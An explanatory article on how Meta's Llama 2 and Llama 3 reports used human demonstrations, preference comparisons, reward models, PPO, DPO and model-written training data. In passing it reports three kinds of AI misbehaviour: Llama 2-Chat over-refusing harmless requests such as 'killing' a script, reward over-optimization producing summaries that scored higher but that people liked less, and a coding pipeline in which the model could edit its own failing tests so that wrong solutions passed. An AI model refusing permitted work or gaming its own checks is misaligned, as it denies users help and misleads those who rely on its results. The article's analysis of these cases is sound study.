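# Human preference rankings and model-written answers in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 reports

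## Two kinds of human data for training a chat model

Meta develops a family of large language models called Llama and publishes their weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run and modify the models. Llama 2, released in July 2023, and Llama 3, released in July 2024, each came with a long technical report on how Meta turned a raw language model into a chat assistant. To get training data for this work, a company can pay people, called annotators, to write the answers the model should give or to read answers written by models and pick the better one. Meta expected to buy mostly written answers for Llama 2 but ended up buying mostly choices between answers. By Llama 3, models were also writing most of the answers used for training.

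A chat model starts as a pretrained model. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text, mostly from the web, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. Llama 2 was pretrained on two trillion tokens. The resulting model has learned a great deal, but it only continues text. If a user types a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), uses "post-training" for everything done to the model after pretraining, and this is the stage that uses annotators' work.

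### One prompt, two jobs

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the first of the two reports, includes a prompt for a poem to help the reader remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each. This prompt is a convenient example for explaining both kinds of human data.

In the first job, the annotator who typed the request also writes the poem. The report's example is in rhyming couplets, with lines like "Helium is second for balloons to have fun!" This is a demonstration, an answer that a person writes for a model to imitate. Training on demonstrations is one form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it works like pretraining on a tiny, expensive body of text. The model receives the request followed by the poem, and at each step the training program raises the probability of the token that the annotator used. Meta's engineers switched off the learning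 signal on the request's tokens, so the model learned to produce poems like this one but not requests.

Every token of the poem counts equally in training. The annotator seems to have got stuck on oxygen and wrote "More than eight (or Oxygen) in atmospheric make", but the model is trained to imitate that line just as much as the helium line. Three years earlier, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had complained that the training objective for imitation makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking a slightly different synonym.

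In the second job, called preference comparison, the annotator writes only the request and gets back two poems. In Meta's setup, these come from two different variants of the model and are generated with varying temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens. One poem might cover all ten elements but rhyme badly, while the other rhymes well but leaves out boron. The annotator chooses one and marks how much better it is on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/ unsure". The comparison records only which poem the annotator preferred for this request and roughly by how much, so it doesn't show the model what a good poem about the elements looks like.

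The demonstration provides far more information than the comparison. It contains more than a hundred tokens, each a separate target. The comparison is one of eight possible marks (two poems, four strengths), so it provides at most three bits about two whole poems and doesn't indicate which line decided the choice. This is presumably what people at Meta meant when they called demonstrations the "denser" signal.

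### From choices to a score

The usual way to put comparisons to work is to train a second model on them, the reward model. It starts as a copy of the language model, but engineers replace the last layer, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. Training adjusts it until the answers that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

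$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

If the reward model gives the chosen poem 1.2 and the rejected poem 0.2, the difference is 1, the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, the sigmoid is about 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. The sigmoid is the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would pick the chosen poem over the rejected one. The correction to the two scores is proportional to one minus the sigmoid, so it is nearly three times as large for a pair in the wrong order by one point as for a pair in the right order by one point.

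The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as any other pair with the same difference. A single score therefore has no meaning until someone sets a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero. The basic loss also doesn't account for how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response.

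### Three ways to train on preferences

Once a developer has a reward model, the simplest next step is rejection sampling. The developer draws several answers to a prompt from the chat model, scores them with the reward model, and fine-tunes on the top one as if a person had written it. Lambert teaches this method before reinforcement learning in *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, a lecture that accompanies the RLHF Book. Rejection sampling helps because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Touvron and colleagues drew up to 100 answers per prompt and found that the gap between the best and median scores widened as the number of answers grew.

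Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The model writes a poem and the reward model scores it. If the score is higher than expected, PPO makes the poem's tokens more probable, and if it is lower, less probable. The expected score comes from a value function, which is also learned, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The updated model writes the next poem. PPO also limits each update. With Meta's setting of 0.2, the objective offers no gain for raising a token's probability more than 20 percent above what it was when the model wrote the poem.

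Developers normally add another restraint, a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

The fraction compares the answer's probability under the current model, $\pi$, with its probability under the original one, $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the difference is penalized. The reward model only estimates what people like, so without the penalty, training tends to produce text that scores well but reads badly.

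Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It starts from a known exact formula for the model that does best on the penalized objective above, given any reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The result is the ranking loss of the previous section, with the log-ratio in place of the score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much easier to implement and more stable than reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced the method in May 2023, left open how well the resulting models handle unfamiliar prompts compared with models that learn from an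 explicit reward model. The paper came too late for anyone planning a chat model at the start of that year.

Strictly, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means using a reward model to train a model towards answers that people prefer, but Lambert notes that in everyday speech the term has come to cover several overlapping methods.

### What OpenAI had shown by 2022

Before Meta built Llama 2, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had compared the two kinds of data on a narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They used the posters' own summaries as demonstrations and collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train language models to score highly on it. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters'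 own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the posters' summaries. The feedback-trained models had learned to write longer summaries, which accounts for some of the gain, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65 percent of the time.

It is unclear how much this result shows about demonstrations in general, because the human-written summaries were whatever Reddit users had added to their own posts. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a commentary on the paper, argued that references of such uneven quality can't test for superhuman summarizing. More important for anyone dividing a budget, Stiennon and colleagues never commissioned a comparable quantity of careful demonstrations. They wanted to, but said it was too expensive, since the comparisons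 had already taken thousands of hours of annotators' time. The experiment therefore showed that comparisons work, but not that they are a better use of money than demonstrations.

Loosening the penalty let the model optimize more strongly for the reward. Its summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

OpenAI next built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which extended the method from one task to nearly anything a customer might type. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and used both kinds of data in sequence. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers for 33,000. The team then ran PPO on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. To save time, the contractors ranked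 four to nine answers at once. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, which works out to at least about 200,000 comparisons for the 33,000 prompts. Pairs from one prompt overlap so heavily that the reward model overfitted when the team trained it on them as if they were independent.

The results made the approach famous. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. From worst to best, the models ranked as follows: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a well-crafted prompt, the model trained on demonstrations, and the model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons. Here too the last model had more human data than the one before it, so the ranking doesn't show how much comparisons help relative to demonstrations. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent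 of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices at about the same rate.

The standard recipe used to be demonstrations, then a reward model, then PPO. In 2026, Lambert and Timbers concluded in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that human demonstrations, reward models and DPO all play a much smaller part in the leading recipes than they once did.

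### Meta's first plan

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Meta's leadership made building its own chat model one of the main priorities. Thomas Scialom, who led the Llama 2 work, told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that he had an annotation budget in the millions of dollars and was accountable for a model that could compete with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. "We had no idea," he said, about whether this would take 100,000 annotations, a million, or ten million, or which kind to collect. OpenAI had published its counts for InstructGPT, but those described a research project with 40 contractors, and no company had released such details for a commercial chatbot.

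He recalled that he first planned to commission 100,000 more demonstrations, plus "a bit of preference" because everyone else was doing it. That would have been more than seven times as many demonstrations as InstructGPT used.

Touvron and colleagues write that many on the team initially preferred demonstrations, "attracted by its denser signal", while reinforcement learning was known for instability and seemed somewhat obscure to language researchers. Ross Taylor, who led Meta's reasoning team, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that a lot of senior people thought reinforcement learning was a dead end and wanted SFT alone. He said those who favored reinforcement learning from the beginning had worked on Galactica, Meta's short-lived language model for science, and its fabrications had convinced them that imitation was the wrong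 objective.

That is a little hard to reconcile with Scialom's case, since he had worked on Galactica and written a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning for text generation, yet still planned to spend mainly on written answers. His own accounts also differ in emphasis. On the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), ten months before the Latent Space interview, he said that he and most researchers around him regarded written answers as the gold standard. With an infinite budget he might have bought nothing else, but he chose RLHF because comparisons take much less time. In this account comparisons were the affordable substitute from the start, whereas in the later one they were almost an afterthought. He gave both accounts after the project had come to rely on comparisons, collecting over a million, and he may have exaggerated his original preference to make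 a better story of changing his mind. The Llama 2 report does confirm that the team initially preferred written answers, but it is harder to say how firm the figure of 100,000 ever was.

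## Llama 2 in 2023: fewer written answers, over a million comparisons

Touvron and colleagues started with millions of ready-made answers from public instruction datasets, but they found many of these datasets too uniform and too low in quality, especially for dialogue. They set those answers aside, paid outside vendors for several thousand newly written demonstrations, and report that results "notably improved", though they give no scores for the change. Meta stopped buying demonstrations when it had 27,540, about twice as many as InstructGPT used and about a quarter of the 100,000 that Scialom remembers planning to add.

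### The check that stopped the writing

To check the quality of the demonstrations it was buying, the team compared 180 annotator-written answers with answers from a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The team was surprised to find that the model's answers were "often competitive with SFT data handwritten by human annotators". It concluded that more of the annotation effort should go into comparisons, and later based a broader argument on the idea that people can judge answers better than they can write them.

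"Often competitive" could mean that the model won half the time or that it usually lost by a little. The report omits the win rate, how the team chose the 180 examples, and whether the readers knew which answers came from a person. A win rate would have been informative even with only 180 examples. If they were chosen at random and the split was even, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way.

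Scialom made a stronger claim to Latent Space a year later. He recalled an evaluation a few weeks into the project, presumably the same one, in which "most of the time the model was better". He first suspected the annotators were bad, then looked at the answers and decided the model was good. The published wording deserves more weight because it dates from the project and dozens of co-authors put their names to it.

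Meta screened its writers with four tests. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing. In a later test, candidates judged the quality of answers and had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the last, they wrote answers to at least six prompts. Content managers then reviewed the writers' demonstrations, fixed small errors and rejected answers that needed major changes. Even so, the report's example of a helpful demonstration is the periodic-table poem with the garbled oxygen line. Touvron and colleagues also found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance, so the check of 180 examples is evidence about one pool of writers.

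Safety training also began with written answers. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out an unsafe answer, such as a request for help with a crime, and then wrote the safe answer the model should have given. The model learned quickly from these examples, and its safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. After a few thousand demonstrations, Meta switched safety training entirely to RLHF. The evidence here is weaker than for general answers, because a more detailed refusal isn't necessarily better.

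### Collecting the comparisons

Meta's annotators compared only two answers per prompt, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked four to nine. Meta's team chose two mainly to collect as many different prompts as possible. Annotators had to choose one answer even when the two seemed equal, but they could rate it "negligibly better/ unsure", the lowest step of the scale, which largely served as a tie.

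Meta ran helpfulness and safety as separate tasks with separate instructions because the two can conflict. Detailed directions for making a bomb, for example, are helpful to the person who asked but unsafe. For safety, annotators wrote adversarial prompts, chose the safer of two answers, and recorded whether each answer was safe at all. Both answers were safe in 47 percent of the pairs, both were unsafe in 35 percent, and only the preferred answer was safe in the remaining 18 percent. Meta left out any pair where the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. So in about a third of the safety data, the reward model could learn which of two unsafe answers was less bad, but it had no safe answer to that prompt to learn from.

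Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches because the model kept changing. A reward model trained on an early version's clumsy answers can quickly become less accurate on a later version's answers, because they are so different from its training data. Before each new round of tuning, Meta therefore collected comparisons of answers from its latest models. It also included the previous version's answers in the next round of annotation, so the same annotations tested the old model against the new one on new prompts. Annotators began with simple prompts and moved on to harder ones.

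The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth 249,356, as Meta brought in more annotators and the existing ones got faster. The last three batches make up 45 percent of the total. Touvron and colleagues list the result beside seven public preference datasets, which they also used to train their reward models:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average turns per dialogue | Average tokens per answer |
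|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 234.1 |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 240.2 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | 1.0 | 35.1 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 3.0 | 88.4 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 1.0 | 138.8 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 3.0 | 46.4 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 | 110.3 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 188.9 |

The dataset from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, is close in size to Meta's, but its examples have only a single turn. The two Anthropic datasets, which also contain multi-turn conversations, are the nearest equivalent, but Meta's is more than eight times as large as both combined.

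Meta collected about 51 comparisons for every demonstration. The ratio in working hours or money must have been smaller, since writing an answer takes much longer than choosing one, but the report gives neither figure.

### Making use of the ratings

Because the basic ranking loss ignores the strength ratings, Meta added a margin, $m$, that depends on them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

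The earlier pair of poems, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, has a loss of 0.31 without a margin. With an illustrative margin of 1, the number inside the sigmoid drops from 1 to 0 and the loss rises to 0.69, the same as for two equal scores under the basic formula. The reward model then has to widen the gap between the scores from 1 to 2 to bring the loss back to 0.31. The margin thus pushes the scores further apart where the annotator saw a bigger difference.

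Meta tried two sets of margins for the ratings from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/ unsure". The smaller set was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the larger set was 3, 2, 1 and 0. With the larger set, the same two poems would have a loss of 2.13 if the annotator had rated the chosen one significantly better.

The margins improved accuracy very little. On Meta's helpfulness test pairs, the reward model's accuracy was 62.5 percent with no margin, 63.0 percent with the small margins and 62.9 percent with the large ones. The gain was larger on pairs rated "significantly better", where accuracy rose from 79.1 percent to 80.4 and 80.7 percent, but the large margins slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. The large margins also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, which worried the team because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

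Other researchers have had somewhat better results with the margin. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) based it on a calculated, continuous measure of preference strength and found that it improved preference modeling across the whole dataset. On the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, the margin alone brought only minor gains. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished once there was more data. Lambert notes that using preference strength has not become standard practice. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces fixed margins with data on which of two preferences is stronger, and uses the score gap of the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one.

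### How well the reward models learned

From each batch, Meta held back 1,000 comparisons as a test. A reward model gets a test pair right if it gives the higher score to the answer that the annotator chose, so guessing would be right half the time. Each of the two reward models did best on its own kind of data:

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
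|---|---:|---:|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/ unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model's accuracy of 63.2 percent on Meta's pairs is lower than that of InstructGPT's reward model, which predicted its contractors' choices about 72 percent of the time. This seems to be mostly because Meta's pairs were harder to judge. The same helpfulness model reached 72.0 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 75.5 percent on OpenAI's summaries, while GPT-4, which the team simply asked to choose the better answer, reached only 58.6 percent on Meta's pairs.

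Because of how Meta collected its data, the pairs became harder to compare as the models improved. Annotators more often faced two good answers, and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply while "significantly better" became rarer. The comparisons were least clear-cut in the weeks when Meta collected the most of them.

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. That is plausible, even though rejection sampling uses the reward model to pick the best of up to 100 answers from one model, and the top few are probably similar in quality. The reward model may often pick the wrong one of those, but the mistake matters little when the answers are that close.

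The accuracy of both small and large reward models was still rising when the data ran out. A year later, Latent Space asked Scialom whether he now knew how much annotation was needed. He said no, but that "it's not plateauing yet".

A ranking loss only compares scores, so it doesn't set a boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Meta therefore added a second term to the safety model's loss to train the model to distinguish them. With this term, the share of unsafe answers the model caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0 to 90.4 percent, while its accuracy at ranking pairs of answers rose by less than a percentage point.

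How much people agree matters too, because a reward model can't reliably predict choices that are partly arbitrary. Meta measured agreement in its separate human evaluation of the finished models, where three people rated each item. It used Gwet's AC2, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and was lower when the two models being compared were about equally good. Agreement on safety averaged 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat's answers.

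The two figures come from different tasks. For helpfulness, raters compared two answers on a seven-point scale, while for safety they graded one answer at a time for violations. Raters also agreed less on safety for models with frequent violations, so the 0.92 is probably high partly because few of Llama 2-Chat's answers gave them anything to disagree about. For the training comparisons, Touvron and colleagues report only that raters agreed more when the two answers were more distinct, so there is no human figure to compare with the reward model's 63.2 percent.

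### Five versions of the chat model

Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF. It used only rejection sampling through the fourth version, then also applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling produced. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the candidate answers. A reward model selected the best ones, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on them.

PPO needs one reward for each answer, but Meta had two reward models. It used the safety score for prompts that it had tagged as risky and for any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. On Meta's test set, 89 percent of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of all the unsafe answers. The PPO stage was short, taking roughly 18 to 37 hours for the largest model, at about 330 seconds per step for 200 to 400 steps.

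The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems, which the team noticed by reading its output. Meta had trained it only on the best answers from the second version. For later versions, the team added the best answers from all earlier rounds. They say this fixed the problem but give no figures. Training a model on its own best answers can evidently weaken a skill, even while its reward scores go up.

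Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. That test favors Llama 2-Chat because Meta had trained it to score well on those same reward models. The lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, but the final version still won more than 60 percent of the time.

Human raters judged Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model and ChatGPT to be about equal. Over roughly 4,000 helpfulness prompts, Llama 2 won 36 percent of comparisons and tied 31.5 percent, which leaves about 32.5 percent for ChatGPT. Meta had given both models the same system prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful, safe and honest. When it repeated the comparison without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2's win rate rose to 44 percent. Style also affected the ratings, as raters preferred Llama 2's phrasing on some factual questions that both models answered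 correctly.

Touvron and colleagues say that the prompts included no coding or reasoning, although one of their sample prompts, a percentage problem about jelly beans, is labeled "reasoning". Leaving out code certainly helped Llama. The pretrained Llama 2 solved 29.9 percent of the short programming tasks in HumanEval, against 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5. Scialom told Latent Space that Meta had collected no annotations for code, reasoning or languages other than English. Llama 2's tie with ChatGPT on this evaluation therefore applies to the kind of conversation that Meta had paid people to judge.

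In September 2023 he told the Super Data Science Podcast that users had two main complaints, weak coding and too much caution. The model might refuse to "kill" a computer script because killing is wrong. He blamed this partly on the system prompt and said he preferred to err on the side of safety in a first release. In Meta's own earlier tests, Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but a far higher share of 210 harmless prompts that the team had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". On both sets, wrongful refusals became more common as Meta added safety data.

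## Llama 3 in 2024 and its successors: answers written by models, selected with human rankings

For Llama 3, Meta addressed code, reasoning and languages other than English, which it had left out of Llama 2's annotation. It released models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in April 2024, then updated both in July and added one with 405 billion. The July release is officially Llama 3.1, though *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls it Llama 3 for short. In each of six rounds of post-training, people wrote prompts and compared answers, while models wrote most of the answers that the next version was trained to imitate.

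### One round of post-training

A round began with annotators talking to the models. An annotator would write instructions for an assistant, then chat with it to see whether it followed them. In one of the report's examples, a cheerful meal-planning assistant has to plan for two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers, reuse leftovers and finish with a grocery list. At each turn, two models answered. Meta had trained them on different data or with different methods, so one might be better at code, for example. The annotator chose an answer and rated how strongly they preferred it on a four-step scale much like Llama 2's.

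For Llama 3, Meta added a step in which annotators improved the winning answer to some prompts. This gave a ranking of three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Annotators could rewrite the answer themselves or tell the model what was wrong and let it try again, so a model wrote some of the edited answers too.

Meta then trained a reward model on the rankings from this round and all earlier ones. It used only the pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest. It may have done this because Llama 2's reward models had done little better than chance on the closest pairs. The report doesn't give the share of comparisons discarded. Meta had already paid for them, but their prompts could still be used in the next step.

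In that step, called rejection sampling, Meta generated 10 to 30 new answers per prompt, usually with the best model from the previous round. The meal plan that the annotator preferred helped train the reward model but didn't normally become the training answer. The reward model chose that answer from meal plans that no annotator had seen. In later rounds, Meta also gave the model writing the candidate answers instructions about tone and format.

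Meta combined the winning answers with other synthetic data and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the mixture. Meta calls this supervised fine-tuning, "even though many of the training targets are model-generated".

The last training step was DPO, for which Meta mainly used the newest comparisons, because they involved answers most like the ones the current model would write. It also made two changes to the method. The first deals with a gap in the DPO loss, which with Meta's setting of 0.1 for $\beta$ is

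$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(0.1\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are the changes in the log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers since DPO began. If the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 5, the difference is 10 and the loss is about 0.31. If they instead fall by 5 and 15, respectively, the difference and the loss are the same, but the model has become about 150 times less likely to write the answer people preferred. Meta therefore added a term, weighted at 0.2, that penalizes the model when the chosen answer becomes less probable.

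The second change removed formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message, from the DPO loss. The preferred and rejected answers both contain these tokens, so training pushed their probability up and down at the same time. Meta suspected that this caused some models to repeat themselves at the end of an answer or break off abruptly.

When Meta (2024) announced the first Llama 3 models in April, it listed PPO alongside DPO. The July report mentions PPO only as a method the team explored. The team found that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The April announcement and July report may describe different models, since all the July results are for Llama 3.1. In the training process described in July, the reward model selected and filtered training answers but no longer scored the model's attempts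 during reinforcement learning.

### How much people contributed

The July report breaks down the human comparisons and the fine-tuning examples by subject:

| Subject | Share of comparisons | Share of fine-tuning examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | not listed | 8.1% |
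| Long documents | not listed | 0.1% |

Code, reasoning and tools make up 13 percent of Llama 3's human comparisons but 36 percent of its fine-tuning examples. People mostly compared answers from general conversation, and for technical subjects Meta relied more on synthetic data that it could check in other ways. The answers people compared averaged 284 tokens, up from 234 in Llama 2.

The report gives no totals for either column. In the model card for the April release, Meta said the fine-tuning data included public instruction datasets and "over 10M human-annotated examples". If nearly all of those examples were comparisons, which is likely but unconfirmed, there would be about seven times as many as Llama 2's 1.4 million. The card doesn't separate comparisons from demonstrations or define an example. In the July report, Meta split each conversation into turns and counted them separately,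 so one long chat could supply several examples.

Three months later, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the card for the July release, reported "over 25M synthetically generated examples" and gave no number for human ones. This figure and the earlier card's 10 million human examples do not give a ratio of model-written to human data, because the cards describe different releases and because a ranking and a synthetic answer serve different purposes in training.

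Meta said more about quality. In the April announcement, it credited some of its biggest improvements to careful curation of the prompts and rankings and to several rounds of checks on the annotators' work. As the models improved, Meta also asked annotators for more complex prompts in areas where the models were still weak.

### What people still wrote

Scialom told Latent Space that Llama 3's post-training "doesn't have any like human written answers there basically, almost". He was describing its first step, turning the new pretrained model into a passable chat model so that annotators could compare its answers. For Llama 2, people had written demonstrations for this step. By 2024 the team expected new human demonstrations to be worse than Llama 2's answers, so it had Llama 2 answer the prompts and trained the new model on the results.

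People had still shaped those answers indirectly, through the demonstrations and comparisons used to train Llama 2. Meta could skip the writing stage because it had already done that work once. A developer without an earlier chat model would have to write demonstrations or use another company's model. Meta's April license barred outsiders from using Llama 3's output to improve other language models, but the July license allowed it.

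Scialom's remark fits ordinary chat answers well, though the report lists "small amounts of human-curated data" among the fine-tuning sources. For example, human annotations from linguists and native speakers made up 2.4 percent of the multilingual fine-tuning data. Multilingual data was 3 percent of the whole mixture, so these annotations were about 7 in every 10,000 examples. They consisted mostly of open-ended prompts.

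People did more of the writing when Meta taught Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. To answer a single request, the model may call a tool, read the result, reason about it and make another call. Comparing only the final answers would reveal little about where a mistake occurred, so annotators compared the model's messages one at a time. When both options had major problems, they edited one, and the conversation continued from the corrected message. They couldn't change what the tool returned. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of basic tool use so that annotators would have less to correct, then gave them harder, multi-step tasks. It didn't use rejection sampling for tool use because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks.

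Scialom described a similar use of editing for code. If both programs are very bad, choosing the better one doesn't give the model a working program to learn from. Rejection sampling doesn't help much either if all 30 sampled programs are broken. An annotator who fixes the better program supplies an answer the model might never have produced by itself. Scialom called this "teacher critic" and saw it as a compromise between demonstrations and comparisons. The July report says that Meta used edited answers to train the reward model, but not how many there were or how often people made the edits themselves.

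For safety training, Meta combined "human-generated data from our vendors" with synthetic data, according to the July model card. It is unclear from the card whether the vendors' staff wrote answers or only prompts. For factual accuracy, Meta collected a limited set of labeled data on sensitive topics where the pretraining text was often contradictory or wrong.

### Where model-written answers failed

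The early rounds produced answers with too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies. Training a model on its own output can reinforce such habits, so Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance these examples. It also scored the quality of each example with the reward model and by prompting a Llama 3 model to grade the answer. The two methods often disagreed, and Meta kept an example if either rated it highly, because this combination found the most good examples in an internal test. Some answers therefore entered the training data because a Llama 3 model graded them highly, even though the reward model, trained on human rankings, didn't rank them near the top.

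A more serious failure came with generated coding data, where Meta found that training the 405B model on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse. The report gives no figures for this result. The 8B and 70B models improved a lot when they trained on a larger model's output, but the 405B model had no larger Llama to learn from.

Training on the model's own unselected answers failed, even though every round of post-training used answers the model had written. The difference is probably selection. In rejection sampling, the reward model keeps one answer in 10 to 30, using scores informed by human rankings. Unselected output includes the model's mistakes along with its successes, with nothing to tell them apart.

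For code, Meta found another source of information by running the programs. Its process went roughly like this:

1. Llama 3 received random snippets of real code and wrote programming problems inspired by them, which kept the problems varied.
2. It wrote a solution to each problem and explained its reasoning in comments.
3. A parser and a linter, programs that inspect code without running it, looked for syntax errors, missing imports and similar faults.
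4. Llama 3 wrote unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the expected results, and Meta ran them on the solution.
5. If anything failed, Llama 3 received the error messages and tried again. Meta kept only the conversations that ended with every check passed.

This produced about a million coding dialogues. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first but then corrected, so the training data included examples of debugging. The checks could miss errors because Llama 3 wrote the tests as well as the code, and it was allowed to change a test that failed. A wrong solution could pass if the code and the tests reflected the same misreading of the problem. Meta acknowledged that the process only approximated correctness.

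Running a program doesn't show whether its documentation is good, so Meta had Llama 3 explain existing code and then try to reconstruct the code from the explanation alone. Llama 3 compared the reconstruction with the original, and Meta kept the highest-scoring examples. This method produced about 1.2 million examples of explanation, documentation, debugging and similar work. The execution-tested dialogues and translations from common programming languages into rarer ones brought the total to more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples.

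Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 judge the correctness and style of coding answers from rejection sampling, and at first kept only answers that passed on both. This strict filter lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many of the hardest prompts. Meta then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed.

For mathematics, Meta divided the work between people and models more clearly. It drew up a taxonomy of mathematical skills, identified those where the model was weak, and asked people for problems that required them. Llama 3 wrote several step-by-step solutions to each problem, and Meta kept those with correct final answers. Because bad reasoning can still reach the right answer, Meta also trained reward models to judge the individual steps. For harder problems, it used these models to guide a search through possible solutions.

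People had little part in making the training examples for long documents. Llama 3 could take in 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and Meta judged it impractical to have annotators read that much for each example. Instead, it cut documents into pieces of 8,000 tokens and had an earlier Llama 3 model write questions and answers about randomly chosen pieces. During training, the new model had to answer the same questions from the entire document, which was much harder. Only 0.1 percent of the mixture needed to be long examples, but without them, fine-tuning caused the model to lose much of the skill with long texts that it had gained in pretraining.

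Meta was warier of synthetic data in languages other than English. It mostly avoided machine translation, which can produce unnatural phrasing and carry over the cultural assumptions of English speakers. It made an exception for mathematical reasoning, where the language is simple, and saw strong gains on a multilingual math test.

### Llama 4 and the Muse models

With Llama 4, Meta relied less on training the model to imitate example answers. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes light supervised fine-tuning, followed by online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own fresh attempts, and then light DPO. The team had found that too much fine-tuning or DPO made the model explore fewer different answers during reinforcement learning, which hurt its accuracy in reasoning, coding and math. It used Llama models to label the fine-tuning examples by difficulty and removed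 more than half of them as too easy. For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters used to teach the smaller ones, it removed 95 percent.

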